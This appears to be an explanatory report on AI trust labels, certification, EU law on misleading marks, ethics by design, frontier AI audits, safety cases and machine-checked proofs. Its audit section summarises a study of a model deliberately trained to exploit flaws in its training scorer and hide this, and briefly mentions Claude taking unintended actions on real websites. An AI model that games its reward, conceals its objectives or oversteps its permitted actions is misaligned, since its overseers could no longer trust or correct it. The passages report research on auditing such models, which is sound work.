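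Ratings of trust can also change while behaviour stays much the same. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels meant to reduce trust. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI system, one inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A label warning of the sycophancy lowered ratings of the AI's moral trustworthiness by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average rating to about the 43rd percentile. It also lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. A label saying only that the system was AI had no detectable effect on these ratings.

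None of the labels much reduced the influence of the AI's advice. People may accept that a system flatters them and still find its advice persuasive in their own case. Experiments that measure only trust or intentions, such as those with imaginary products, may therefore overstate how much a label would change people's behavior.

### Choosing among good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can make good use of imperfect information about quality. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Every correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents.

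Good systems were right 90% of the time. Bad ones, the "lemons" of Akerlof's article, were right only 15% of the time. Depending on the group, lemons made up 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems on offer. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. The score therefore worked like a label that every maker has to apply for, with no wrongful failures and a 33% false-pass rate. By Bayes' rule, a system with a high score had an 87.5% chance of being good when 30% of systems were lemons, 66.7% when 60% were, and 25% when 90% were.

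Participants who saw the scores didn't use AI significantly more or less often, but they chose better systems when they did. With 30% lemons, they earned about 36 more coins per task than participants who didn't see the scores, equivalent to 1.2 more correct answers out of ten. With 60% lemons, the gain was about 24 coins, or 0.8 correct answers. With 90% lemons, it was only 8 coins, which could be due to chance. Most of the high-scoring systems were then lemons too, so even a careful participant had little to gain from choosing one.

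Another group faced 90% lemons but also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which identified the good ones with certainty. These participants earned much more than the others in that market, but they left only 57.7% of their decisions to AI. By answering the rest themselves, they lost about 147 coins on average, or nearly five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI might explain this.

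Unlike the studies of imaginary products, this experiment had a right answer. But participants had much better information than most buyers. They knew how often a lemon got a high score, and they learned after each decision whether it was correct. The lemons were also unrealistically bad, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The experiment shows that people can benefit from an imperfect signal when they know its false-pass rate and not too many products are bad. This is a good reason for certifiers to measure and publish that rate.

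### Pass/fail labels and graded labels

When a label is either present or absent, buyers can't tell whether a product without one failed certification or its maker never applied. Pfeuffer tested an alternative, a three-level label drawn like a traffic light, with 100 people in Germany and Austria. They rated hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a red, yellow or green label and others had none.

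Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product rose with the level on the label. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a higher level. Short advertising slogans did not affect their trust. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow-labelled ones. Pfeuffer (2025) had already found this pattern with 102 participants and a label that covered only data security and privacy.

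People who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random and deliberately set no thresholds for them, so the more knowledgeable participants were relying more heavily on labels that were not based on any assessment. Education about AI may therefore not protect people from trust-washing unless it also teaches them to ask how a product earned its label.

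Pfeuffer favours graded labels because they distinguish a poor product from one that nobody has assessed. But if unlabelled products seem as good as yellow ones, the maker of a red product will do better without a label. Erlei and colleagues describe the standard economic theory, in which voluntary disclosure solves this problem. In this theory, nearly every seller discloses because buyers assume the worst about those who don't, but Pfeuffer's participants did not make that assumption about unlabelled products.

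A graded scheme would therefore work better if it were compulsory, or if products without a grade had to say so. The EU's energy label works partly because makers of inefficient refrigerators can't leave it off. The experiment by de Almeida and colleagues offers some support for requiring ungraded products to say so, because people who had seen a label became more sceptical of a system that openly lacked one.

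Grades also give a certifier more ways to be lenient. With three levels, a maker can shop around for a better grade at two thresholds instead of one, although moving up one grade may be worth less than turning a failure into a pass. Separate grades for each quality, like those of VDE SPEC 90012, give a buyer more information than a single colour but take longer to read. Interviewees described by the Lamarr Institute thought a label was simpler and quicker than any other format, and many would use one alongside fuller reports.

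Neither of Pfeuffer's experiments compared graded labels with pass/fail ones, so the case for grades is still mostly theoretical. A useful label for the hospital's note-summarising program might give the measured rate of missed allergies for each group of patients, with a colour beside each figure. The manager could read the colours in a few seconds and check the numbers before buying.

### The law on misleading marks

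Buyers can't judge most labels for themselves, so they depend partly on the law to keep false ones off the market. In the EU, the main protection for consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Its annex lists practices that are always unfair, whether or not an authority can show that they affected anyone's decision. They include displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product.

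The annex also covers traders that have an approval but break its terms. This could apply to a company that puts its ISO/IEC 42001 certification mark on a consumer chatbot, against the rules for those certificates.

The directive applies a more general test to marks that the annex doesn't cover. A true statement can still be unlawful if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. An app that displayed a privacy seal as proof that its medical advice was safe might well fail this test, but an authority would have to argue the case on its facts.

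The annex is of little use against seals that companies invent for themselves, because a company doesn't need anyone's authorisation to display its own "trusted AI" badge. The EU has closed this gap for sustainability labels with Directive 2024/825. From 27 September 2026, traders may display a sustainability label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, accept any trader that can meet them, and suspend or withdraw the label when a trader stops complying. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, must monitor compliance.

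AI labels have no equivalent rule of their own, but this one may cover some of them. It applies to marks that promote a product's social or environmental characteristics, and the directive's recitals mention human rights and equal treatment as examples of the social ones. A "fair AI" badge could arguably count as a sustainability label, but a badge for accurate or secure AI almost certainly would not. Authorities or courts would have to decide whether a "trustworthy AI" badge counts.

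These rules also protect only consumers, so they do not cover the hospital manager, who is buying for an organisation. A separate 2006 EU directive prohibits misleading advertising to businesses, but it has no list of banned marks. Some countries give business buyers more protection. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission relied on a general ban on deceptive practices in its case against TRUSTe.

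Extending the sustainability rule to all AI labels would remove self-awarded badges from consumer products. But it would still permit the worked example's label, which goes to 60% of unsound applicants, because the rule requires independent monitoring but doesn't limit false passes. A stronger rule would require back-checks like Gujarat's and make each scheme publish the share of its certified systems that failed them. The share would be about 35% for the label in the example, where 30% of all systems on the market are unsound.

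## Ethics by design and audits after the fact

By the time anyone certifies or labels an AI system, its developers have made many of the decisions that determine how safe it can be. Ethics by design is an attempt to influence those decisions by turning ethical requirements into design choices and tests from the start of development. An after-the-fact audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, once the main design decisions are final, though possibly before the system goes on sale.

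### From values to design choices

The European Commission recommends a version of ethics by design to the AI research projects it funds. Those projects must pass an ethics review but don't have to use this method. Two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed it between 2019 and 2021, starting from six values: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability.

The design team first checks whether the purpose of its system is compatible with these values. If it isn't, the team should change the purpose or abandon the project. Otherwise the team turns each value into requirements for that system, and the requirements into tasks for each stage of development, from setting objectives to final testing. The full method has 63 tasks.

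For example, transparency requires that users know they are dealing with an AI system. The designers plan a notice, check that no other feature could make the system pass for a person, and build the notice. At the end, they test whether users understand it and treat any misunderstanding like any other bug.

The method's developers preferred tasks to open discussion because they doubted that most engineers have the training to recognise and weigh ethical problems. They think engineers can handle routine problems, such as biased data, the same way they handle reliability or security. For unusual problems, they recommend that an ethicist assess the project early.

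Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is older and less prescriptive. Designers identify the people a system will affect and what they value, study those people through interviews or observation, and examine how particular features help or hinder those values. They go back and forth between these activities as the design changes. They also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it.

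Because value-sensitive design has no fixed list of values, a team may discover a value that the European list leaves out. But people's values conflict, and the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the approach lacks an ethical theory for deciding which should prevail. A fixed list doesn't remove this difficulty, since its values can conflict too.

### Designing a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that ranks emergency department patients by how urgently they need treatment. Nurses will use the ranking to decide whom to treat next. The developer has records of 200,000 past visits and must choose a target variable, the outcome the model learns to predict. The records show which patients doctors admitted to a ward, so admission is a convenient stand-in for urgency.

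Using predicted hospital admission to rank patients by urgency is dangerous. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but often goes home the same day. Doctors may admit a frail patient with a mild infection because nobody can look after them at home. If doctors admit 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, a model that predicts admission accurately will rank the mild infection above the allergic reaction. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual admissions would not detect this problem.

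A team that followed the European method could catch this when it turned well-being into a requirement, such as putting patients who need treatment within 15 minutes at the top of the queue. The records don't show who those patients were, so two nurses each review the same 20,000 visits. At three minutes a visit, this takes them 2,000 hours in total. The team trains the model on the nurses' judgments and decides in advance that, to pass its test, the model must put at least 99% of these patients in the top priority group. The team also records who chose the target, which alternatives they rejected and why.

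The team wants the model to pass this test separately for patients who use an interpreter, which is only possible if the hospital records which patients do. Collecting that information would help the team check for fairness but reduce patients' privacy. The European method has no formula for weighing the two, so the team has to decide and record its reasons. Value-sensitive design would help, because the team would have consulted patients as indirect stakeholders.

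The table shows which decisions a later audit could no longer change cheaply.

| Decision | During design | After launch | Cheap to change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the model | The hospital can hire another triage nurse instead | It has signed a contract and reorganised its staff | No |
| What the model predicts | The team can compare several targets | The developer must relabel records, retrain the model and repeat the tests | No |
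| Which data to collect | Staff can start recording interpreter use | Nobody can reliably recover what staff never recorded | No |
| What the system logs | Engineers can store every ranking and every time a nurse overrules it | Investigators can't reconstruct earlier decisions | No, for past cases |
| The score that triggers an alert | The team picks a provisional figure | Engineers can change a setting and retest | Usually |
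| The wording on the screen | Designers try several versions | Designers can replace it | Yes |

An auditor would probably never consider the first decision in the table, because auditors normally compare a system with a standard. A triage model can meet every standard for triage models even if the hospital would have been better off with another nurse.

### How much more late changes cost

The evidence that faults in ordinary software become far more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed is weaker than supporters of early intervention often assume. Menzies, Nichols, Shull and Layman (2017) studied 171 software projects in "Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?" and found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort. The teams worked in an unusually disciplined way, and a coding error is much easier to isolate than a badly chosen target.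 Still, the result is a good reason to work out which decisions are hard to reverse instead of assuming that they all are.

Developers can sometimes fix even a badly chosen prediction target. "Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations" (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's treatment costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this difference in illness at the same score would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

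The researchers then worked with the developer on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This was a great success for an after-the-fact audit, and it was possible because the health data already existed. An audit of the triage model could not make the same kind of correction if nobody had recorded how urgent each case was. The audit also came late. The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 and published in 2019, so the better target could not help patients whom the program had wrongly passed over in the meantime.

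### A more ambitious kind of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a far more thorough audit than most AI companies now undergo. It would apply to developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

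Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and others for the company behind AIUC-1. They know the work well, and their employers could benefit if audits became standard.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. Under the proposal, they would also see training logs, records of release decisions and reports of past incidents. They would interview staff and run tests on versions of a model without its safeguards. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The company should not be able to watch the tests or train its models on them. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should hold that against it.

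An experiment at Anthropic gives some support for giving auditors deep access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit quirks in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know this tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The sample was small, however, and the training data contained unusually direct clues.

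The proposed audit would also cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can lead readers to a wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditors examine a company's flagship product, while its staff use a riskier model with wider permissions.
- The company changes the product's filters or tools after the audit.
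- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination.
- The public service is secure, but thieves could steal the model from the company's servers and run it without any safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. They would examine hardware partly because unexplained use of computing power could be a sign of an undisclosed training run. An audit of this scope would have included the internal evaluations in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover those evaluations.

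The auditors would examine some things more often than others. They might review a company's safety culture once a year, look at a new model when the company releases it, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. Findings would lapse after a material change to the system.

Under the rules Brundage and colleagues propose, the lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and payment could not depend on the result. People who moved between the company and the auditing firm would have to wait before working on the company's audits. Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports this concern about dependence. However, they treat outside payment or independently selected teams as part of the audit only at the two highest levels of their scheme.

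### What the assurance levels mean

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level indicates how confident the auditors are in their findings.

| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | They spend a few weeks on one system, with some internal information | The auditors found no glaring problem in that system | Practice may differ from the documents, and there may be riskier systems |
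| AAL-2, moderate | They spend months on records, interviews and repeats of the company's tests | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said, and it uses the model that the auditors tested | There may be problems outside the sample, or a long-running deception |
| AAL-3, high | They monitor the company for years, with full access | The findings are very likely true of the company as a whole | Someone may have sabotaged the monitoring or tampered with hardware |
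| AAL-4, very high | Several teams verify continuously, inspect hardware and make surprise visits | The findings hold even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat | The company may have a method of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Readers could easily mistake these levels for safety grades. An AAL-3 audit might conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor, while a very safe company might have had only an AAL-1 audit. A company that advertised itself as "AAL-2 audited" without publishing the findings would be trust-washing if it knew that customers would mistake the level for a safety grade.

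The first two levels are mainly useful for finding mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-1 the auditors largely take the company's word. At AAL-2 they rely on direct evidence but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A clean report at either level is therefore weak evidence that a company isn't lying.

Yet Brundage and colleagues recommend these levels for now, with AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they called both estimates uncertain.

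The proposal's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. Those sums are small for a leading AI company. A hospital would not spend $300,000 to check one triage model, and the proposal wouldn't cover that model anyway because it isn't general-purpose. But if the hospital bought a triage product built on a frontier model, it would need both an audit of the model's developer and a test in its own emergency department.

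The levels do not yet have error rates, so a reader can't tell whether "very likely" means that one finding in 20 is wrong or one in 200. Researchers could estimate these rates by planting faults for auditors at each level to look for, as in the experiment with the hidden objective.

### What each approach can find

The developers of the triage model know things that an auditor may never learn, for example that somebody suggested a better target and the team rejected it because labelling would have taken too long. They can also fix a fault before it affects any patient.

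But developers on the same team share assumptions. If everyone building a tool for emergency departments treats hospital admission as a measure of urgency, they won't correct the mistake in a design meeting. An outsider who has worked in several emergency departments might notice it within an hour. Auditors who visit many developers can also recognise faults they have seen elsewhere.

Some faults appear only in use. Night staff, for example, may follow the ranking without question because they are too busy to check it. Designers can anticipate this and test for it in a simulation, but they can't observe it until the model is running. An auditor can then watch the nurses, but can find out what they did before the audit only if the designers built in a log of how often nurses overrule the ranking.

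Auditors are more independent than designers, who assess their own work. Auditors can also publish a summary of their findings, although it may leave out whatever the company considers sensitive. Design records usually stay inside the company, so patients and buyers have to trust that the team kept them honestly.

Each approach can also improve the other. A team that expects an auditor to ask why it chose its target has a reason to choose carefully, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies may invest in safeguards earlier if they anticipate outside review. Good design records, in turn, give the auditor a starting point.

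None of this evidence shows which approach prevents more harm. The European method is a procedure and *Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal, so neither is a trial. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of fixing software, Marks and colleagues counted successful investigations, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated who would get extra care under a different score. Researchers could compare the approaches directly by randomly assigning hospital software projects to ethics by design, an outside audit, both or neither, and then counting delayed treatments and deaths. They would need many projects because serious harm is rare.

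### Box-ticking in design, and audits that come too late

Ethics by design can become box-ticking as easily as a checklist like ALTAI can. The triage team could sign off on every task and still train the model on admissions as planned.

Time pressure makes this more likely. The method's developers respond to the complaint that it is cumbersome by suggesting that even half a percent of a project's working time could amount to weeks or months. But in a project of five person-years, half a percent is between five and six working days, or about 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Not every task applies to every project, but some, such as consulting patients, would use up the whole allowance.

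The developers of the method also expect the final ethical tests to be little more than a formality if the team has done everything else properly. That expectation is risky when a team assesses its own work, because people who regard a test as a formality are unlikely to look hard for failures. The triage model's worst fault would only appear if somebody questioned the target. A hospital could reduce the risk by having an emergency doctor from elsewhere review the target before training begins, when it is still easy to change.

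An audit may find the fault too late for anyone to act on it. The developer may have replaced the model. Even if the triage model is still in use, the hospital may already have moved two nurses to other wards, and its managers will have a strong reason to prefer a small adjustment to starting again.

An audit before release avoids some of this. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American governments' AI institutes found problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. But an auditor who arrives a week before launch will find it much easier to get a filter changed than to get the model retrained. Companies may also use a model internally for months before release, so harm can occur before the audit starts.

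### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

For the triage model, the main claim might be that it doesn't delay urgent patients more than the hospital's existing system does. This could depend on three smaller claims: the target reflects real urgency, the model puts urgent patients near the top, and nurses notice when it ranks a patient wrongly. The evidence might be how often the two nurses agreed on the labels, the model's results on recent visits that weren't in its training data, and a simulation in which the researchers gave nurses deliberately bad rankings.

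A safety case connects ethics by design to auditing. If the team starts the safety case early, it will discover that it has no evidence that admission reflects urgency, and it will still have time to choose another target. An auditor can later go through the same argument and challenge its weakest step. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors at AAL-2 verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases, and at AAL-3 they directly verify everything material.

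Writing out the argument also makes it easier to see how uncertain the conclusion is. If the three smaller claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73% (0.9³). A reader who found each step convincing might not expect that number to be so low.

The main danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to write an argument that a system is safe will naturally collect evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared the Nimrod's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

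Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open". An independent adviser also took part, so adding an outsider is not enough if the outsider shares the assumption.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. For the triage model, the hospital could pay a second team to write the opposing case from the same data. That team might start with patients who went home quickly after urgent treatment, and it would find the allergic reactions. Someone who doesn't lose money if the launch is late would still need to judge between the two teams.

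### Machine-checked proofs

Developers can prove some narrow claims about a program mathematically instead of arguing for them. In formal verification, an engineer states precisely what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets this specification, and a small, well-studied proof checker checks every step. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects a proof with a faulty step.

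Until recently, formal verification took too much expert labour for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

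The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzzing can't cover every input. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer testing a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. Claude proved that for every input below 64 megabytes, the test programs finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of their built-in checks. Claude also found and patched bugs that years of testing had missed.

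This is far stronger than the evidence from any test or audit described above, but it applies to much less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries' code, and the rest of the code may have other bugs. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task at a time, so they don't cover a library that does several things at once on a different processor.

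Other projects also depend on an accurate translation. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes software that converts code from the programming language Rust into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, where AI models then prove it correct. If the conversion changed what the code does, the proof would apply to a different program. A proof also covers only the property the engineer specified, so a correct proof can leave a mistake in the specification undetected.

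In the triage system, a proof could establish that the software never drops a patient from the queue and always lists the highest score first. These properties matter because a patient missing from the screen could die in the waiting room. Engineers would write the specification during design, and an auditor could run the checker again years later without relying on the developer's word. But nobody knows how to write "this patient needs a doctor now" as a statement about code. A model trained on admissions could therefore put the patient with the allergic reaction near the bottom, even if the proofs about its queue were valid.

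## Does certification make products and workplaces safer?

Researchers have compared injuries, pollution and insurance claims at certified and uncertified firms for decades, but nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI certificates. Results from other fields are therefore the best available guide to what an AI certificate might achieve, though certifiers and governments often overstate what they show.

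### What "certified firms are safer" can mean

Suppose several hundred companies sell note-summarising programs, and some of the programs get certified. A year later, the certified programs omit an allergy from 40 summaries in 10,000 and the uncertified ones from 90. The certifier advertises that certification cuts errors by more than half.

But the certified vendors were already better before they applied. Their programs omitted 60 allergies in 10,000, compared with 100 for the other vendors. This pre-existing difference between certified and uncertified firms is a selection effect.

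To estimate the treatment effect, the change that certification caused, researchers need to know how the certified vendors would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so they look for uncertified vendors that were similar beforehand. Suppose such a group also started at 60 errors and improved to 50 over the same year, perhaps because everyone got a better language model, while the certified vendors improved to 40. Certification then reduced errors by 20%, from 50 to 40. That accounts for 10 of the 50 errors that separate certified programs from the average uncertified one, and selection accounts for the other 40.

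The hospital manager may not care about this distinction, because a certified program makes fewer than half as many errors, whatever the reason. But a health minister considering compulsory certification should care a great deal, because a legal requirement can't turn careless vendors into the kind that volunteered. The minister should expect an improvement closer to 20% than 56%. It could be even smaller if reluctant vendors do the minimum, as some of Ontario's surgical teams may have done with their compulsory checklist.

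If the vendors with the worst records seek certification to repair their reputations, it might improve their programs a lot and still leave those programs worse than average. The minister should then encourage certification, even though the manager should be wary of certified programs.

### How researchers separate the two effects

Researchers usually start by estimating each firm's probability of getting certified, called a propensity score, from characteristics such as its size, industry and past record. They pair each certified firm with one or more uncertified firms that had a similar score, then compare how much the two groups changed (a difference-in-differences comparison). In the example, the certified vendors improved by 20 and the matched uncertified vendors by 10, so the estimated effect is 10.

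Matching needs a large pool of firms because few adopt a standard at any one time. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, using data in which only about 0.6% of firms adopted it in a given year.

The method assumes that without certification both groups would have changed by the same amount, and this can be wrong. A vendor might hire a new head of safety who fixes the program and also applies for a certificate. The method would then attribute the improvement to certification, even though it would have happened anyway. Or a factory that normally has five injuries a year might have nine, which leads its managers to apply for a certificate, and then have five again the next year. An uncertified factory matched only on its long-run average would show no such fall, so certification would seem to have prevented four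 injuries when the number had only returned to normal.

### Workplace injuries

The most encouraging evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that became the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers an organisation's procedures and doesn't set a maximum number of accidents. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to the injury figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces.

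Workplaces that adopted the standard already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After matching adopters with similar workplaces that had not adopted it, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%, and reduced those serious enough for the employer to move the worker to another job or restrict their duties by 24%.

If these estimates are right, American buyers could use the certificate to find safer suppliers, and getting it also made the suppliers safer. That would be evidence against the view that auditing procedures is always a ritual. Injuries apparently fell even though OHSAS auditors mostly worked for certification bodies that the client had chosen and paid.

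BSI, the British Standards Institution, which sells this kind of certification, overstates the research by describing it as able to "conclusively prove" the benefit. BSI says the analysis rested on roughly 300 certified workplaces, and matching them with similar uncertified ones can't rule out other causes of the improvement, such as a new head of safety. Employers also record their workers' injuries themselves. A certified employer might keep better records, which would hide some of the improvement, or discourage workers from reporting injuries, which would exaggerate it.

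Danish accident records are less encouraging. Two years before certification, 805 employers that went on to certify their safety systems already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents than 12,297 matched employers, and certification brought no further reduction. A Danish job seeker could still use the certificate to find a safer employer, even though getting it seems to have changed little. The Danish result and the more encouraging one could both be correct, because severe accidents are rarer than injuries in general, so a modest improvement is harder to detect, and Danish employers may have had less room to improve.

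Levine and Toffel's study tested whether ISO 9001, a quality management standard, also makes workplaces safer. They compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a matched sample and found that adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, injury rates fell slightly at adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. These results don't justify relying on ISO 9001 to prevent accidents.

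The OHSAS result may not fully apply to AI. A management system works by getting people to notice and correct faults, so the same procedures will probably achieve less if faults in AI are rarely noticed. Everyone nearby knows when a worker breaks an arm, and the cause is often easy to find, but possibly nobody notices when a program leaves out a penicillin allergy.

### Pollution and certificates on paper

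ISO 14001 applies the management-system approach to the environment. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) say it has a "weak sword" because it does little to monitor or punish companies that break their promises. Even so, they found that among more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the certified ones cut their emissions more than the others.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list at least four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavily polluting facilities may seek certification to reduce public pressure and inspections. In that case, certification could have little effect on pollution, or even be associated with more of it.

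A statistical method called instrumental variables can help separate the effect of certification from a firm's prior good intentions. Researchers look for an "instrument", something that makes a firm more likely to get certified but has no other connection with its pollution. A foreign customer's sudden demand that all its suppliers get certified might qualify. If pollution then falls at the affected firms, the demand is a more convincing explanation than their prior intentions. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, applied this method to American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective way to reduce toxic releases from large firms. However, it is hard to prove that an instrument has no other connection with the result, and the method depends on this.

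Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found a simpler reason for the mixed results, which is that some facilities had implemented ISO 14001 more thoroughly than others. As a group, certified facilities did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well did better, but those that had implemented it poorly were no different from uncertified facilities. The study thus linked decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan described it, to environmental performance.

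An average effect can mislead a buyer. If half the certified firms cut their errors by 20% and the other half change nothing, the average reduction is about 10%, but no firm achieves that figure. A buyer can't tell from the certificate which group a firm belongs to. A study that recorded only whether an AI vendor held ISO/IEC 42001 certification would miss this difference, so researchers would also need to know what the vendor changed after getting certified.

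### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic defences against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection from malicious software and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

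These criteria are much more specific than those of a management-system standard. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites research from 2015 in which the five defences dealt with 99% of the internet vulnerabilities studied. Pye Tait also surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a management-system standard for information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they had only some of the five defences, even though their systems for managing security were certified.

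The 2015 research is good evidence that the defences work, but a certificate helps only if it leads organisations to install defences they would otherwise lack. Supporters most often quote a figure from insurance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 2022 organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark put the figure at 92% and, according to the UK government's published text, said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

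The insurance figures don't prove that certification makes organisations safer, because the two groups were different kinds of organisation, even though they had the same policy. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million organisations that could have applied held a certificate. Organisations in the most willing 1% are likely to be unusual in other ways too. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that the scheme's users "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure". Users thought it highly likely that they would have installed the defences without the scheme, though the evaluators suspected some overconfidence.

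Insurance has its own selection effects. An uncertified company may have bought cover because it expected trouble, while many small certified organisations get £25,000 of cover free with their certificate. If the comparison includes these organisations, some may make fewer claims because they forget they have a policy.

Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If uncertified organisations make 10 claims per 1,000 and certified ones make 2, the certified ones would need to have made only 2 before they were certified. The defences also block known kinds of attack, so some real benefit seems likely, though 80% is probably too high an estimate.

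The government could get a better estimate from its own contracts. In the survey, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations are less likely to have been unusually keen on security. Researchers could compare their claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that won contracts without the requirement.

Clark also said that organisations have fewer incidents involving their suppliers when they require those suppliers to be certified. Of the 315 users who answered Pye Tait Consulting's question about this, 8% had noticed a fall in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say. These answers are weak evidence either way, because many organisations don't count such incidents.

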